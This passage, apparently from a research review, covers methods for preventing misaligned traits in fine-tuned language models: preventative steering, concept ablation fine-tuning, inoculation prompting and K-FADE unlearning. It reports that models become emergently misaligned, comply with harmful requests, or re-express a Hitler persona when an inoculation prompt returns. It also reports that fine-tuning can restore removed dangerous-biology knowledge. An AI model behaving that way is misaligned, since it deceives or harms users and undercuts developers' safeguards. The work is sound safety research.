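If *a* is 1 and *t* is 5, ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model at 5. Steering with *c* = 4 leaves it at 1, where it started, and *c* = 2 leaves it at 3. Steering away from the trait, with *c* = −2, leaves it at 7, higher than without steering. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can produce a trait in more than one way. But *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports an effect in the predicted direction. Misalignment spread more widely when a model was fine-tuned on bad medical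 advice while being steered away from a misaligned persona.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a problem many companies have. Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to state things it isn't sure of, because training it to state an unfamiliar fact is much like training it to make one up. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each in 20 wordings. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 6 to 93 percent, but it also hallucinated more.

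Both run-time and preventative steering brought hallucination back to its starting level. With run-time steering, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 percent, because the vector that suppressed made-up facts also suppressed facts the model had just learned. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79 percent and MMLU scores hardly changed. When Chen and Arditi used preventative steering on ordinary medical data that didn't encourage any bad trait, sycophancy and hallucination fell below their normal levels, again without a visible drop in MMLU scores.

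These tests didn't cover refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three models fine-tuned on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination. That training raised the traits from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. The table shows how much of each trait remained with the strongest steering, and the percentage of harmful requests the models answered with and without that steering.

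| Model | Trait | Trait remaining | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

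The steering only partly suppressed the traits, and the hallucination vector changed refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at low steering strengths, when the models still hallucinated more than 96 percent of the time. Across steering strengths, MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points for any model and trait, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, so neither measure would have revealed the side effect on refusal.

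This side effect was mostly welcome. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data alone had badly damaged refusal, and the steering may have prevented some of that damage. But the sycophancy vector made Llama slightly more likely to answer harmful requests, and in every model the direction of change differed between safety benchmarks. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which could explain why Tang and colleagues found the traits harder to suppress.

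### Removing the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deletes the unwanted direction from the model's activations throughout training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested it on emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. They searched the activations for directions linked to the fine-tuning data, read the texts that activated each direction most, and picked out the directions about topics such as crime and violence. They then fine-tuned the model with those directions deleted and ran the finished model without deleting anything.

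CAFT made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and six times rarer in a Mistral model with 24 billion, although the introduction to the same post gives the reduction as tenfold. The models still wrote insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote as much insecure code, so CAFT didn't work just by making the models learn less. Deleting random directions reduced misalignment less than CAFT did.

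The models still learned the task, which matters to a developer who needs the fine-tuning to succeed. Nadaf prevented misalignment in another Qwen model by deleting directions throughout fine-tuning, but that model also lost the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

*Persona vectors* suggests that CAFT may sometimes work for an unintended reason. Deleting a direction sets the activations' component along it to zero. If a well-behaved model's activations average −3 along an "evil" direction, deleting that direction has the same average effect as adding 3. Deletion would then push the model toward evil during training, as preventative steering does.

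Casademunt replied that deletion changes the activations and also blocks the gradient along the deleted directions, which keeps training from teaching earlier layers to write to those directions. The CAFT researchers tested each effect separately. In one of their two models, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, it had no effect, but blocking the gradient alone recovered most of the benefit.

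A later test partly supported the objection. Casademunt steered both models by a constant amount during training. The steering that reduced misalignment moved activations in the same direction as deletion in the model where changing the activations had been enough, and in the opposite direction in the other. Deletion therefore probably steers one model toward misalignment and the other away from it. The objection seems right about the first model, but in the second CAFT works despite the push from deletion. Casademunt doesn't know why blocking the gradient was enough in only one of them.

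CAFT can also fail if the model learns to use a direction that the researchers didn't delete. kh4dien and colleagues mention this risk and note that choosing which directions to delete takes a lot of manual work.

### Does prevention survive a second fine-tuning?

The Wikipedia experiment is fairly clear evidence that filtered knowledge stays removed after further fine-tuning. Whether the same is true of traits is unknown, because neither Chen and Arditi nor kh4dien and colleagues fine-tuned their protected models again.

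Preventing a model from learning a trait offers some hope of a lasting result, because if the weights never learned the trait, later training has no hidden copy to uncover. But the model was already capable of the behavior. Nadaf found the directions behind emergent misalignment in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, and adding them to its activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Prevention can at best leave a model as it was before, and new data that rewards the trait would still teach it.

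A model trained with preventative steering, which adds a vector during training, might instead learn to behave badly whenever something similar to the vector is present. Evidence for this worry comes from inoculation prompting, a similar method that uses words rather than a vector. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

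Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, inoculated models against training that made them identify as Hitler. In one experiment, none of the inoculated models did so without a system prompt, but they did so 90 percent of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Close paraphrases of that prompt also brought the behavior back. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11 percent to 2 percent, but the rate rose to 13 percent under some other prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts restore more of the behavior when they produce activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

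Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations on every input, so it could in principle recreate the conditions of the steered training without any special prompt. No one has shown this for preventative steering. One could test it directly by fine-tuning three models on the same ordinary customer data: one trained on the bad data with preventative steering, one trained on the bad data without it, and one that never saw the bad data. If the steered model ended up more flattering than the one that never saw the bad data, the prevention would have worn off.

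*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the closest existing experiment. Researchers applied inoculation during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned the models on risky advice. One inoculated model gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21 in that domain and 0.17 elsewhere, compared with 0.49 and 0.41 without inoculation. The protection therefore partly survived later training that encouraged bad behavior, which is a harder test than fine-tuning on ordinary customer data. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better in the domain of the training data and about as well outside it.

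### Putting the removal back

A company that keeps control of its model can also repeat the removal each time fine-tuning undoes it. Restoring refusal can take little data, since ten safety examples were enough in some of the collapsed models described earlier. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents K-FADE, an unlearning method that produces a change to the model that a company can store and add again after fine-tuning.

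K-FADE looks for the weight change *δ* that makes the forget set less probable while disturbing other text as little as possible. For a small change, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions on the retain set is about

*½ δᵀGδ*

The matrix *G* measures how sensitive those predictions are to each combination of weights. If *g* is the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest, the best change for a given amount of disturbance is proportional to

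*G⁻¹g*

If two weights affect the forget set equally, so that *g* = (1, 1), but the retain set is 100 times as sensitive to the first, the change is proportional to (0.01, 1). Nearly all of it falls on the second weight, which has little effect on other text. For a real model, *G* would be far too large to store, so McKinney and colleagues use a compact approximation.

In eight steps, K-FADE cut Zephyr's score on dangerous biology from 64.3 to 30.1 percent. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.2 points, and its predictions on ordinary instructions changed about 40 percent less than with RMU. But nearly all of the lost biology knowledge returned after 200 steps of fine-tuning on related papers. When the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia, K-FADE's removal held up better than RMU's but still weakened.

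The stored change remains useful afterwards. Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones gives the update, and the company adds it to the fine-tuned model:

*θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)*

This lowered the biology score again, even for models that had been trained directly on the forget set. Updates from RMU and another unlearning method transferred less well. Adding an update takes almost no compute, so a company could do it after every customer's fine-tuning job.

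McKinney and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which model they fine-tuned. Their formula treats the fine-tuned and unlearned models as separate descendants of the original, but they also describe the experiment as fine-tuning the unlearned model. If they did that, the weights may still contain most of the first update, as the steered models of Glass and colleagues still contained their edit after refusal had returned. Adding the update again would then nearly double it. By the formula above, doubling *δ* quadruples the disturbance to other text, and repeating this after every round of fine-tuning could make the disturbance severe. A company can avoid the problem by always fine-tuning the original model and adding the update once at the end.

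The published comparison measures only how well the models could answer biology questions after the update. A company would also need to check that the customer's model still does what the customer trained it to do. The update was computed for the original weights, so it could become outdated after heavy fine-tuning, like an old steering vector.

The method works for a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers and doesn't release the weights. But someone who downloads an open-weight model has no reason to add the update back, and a malicious user would want to leave it out.
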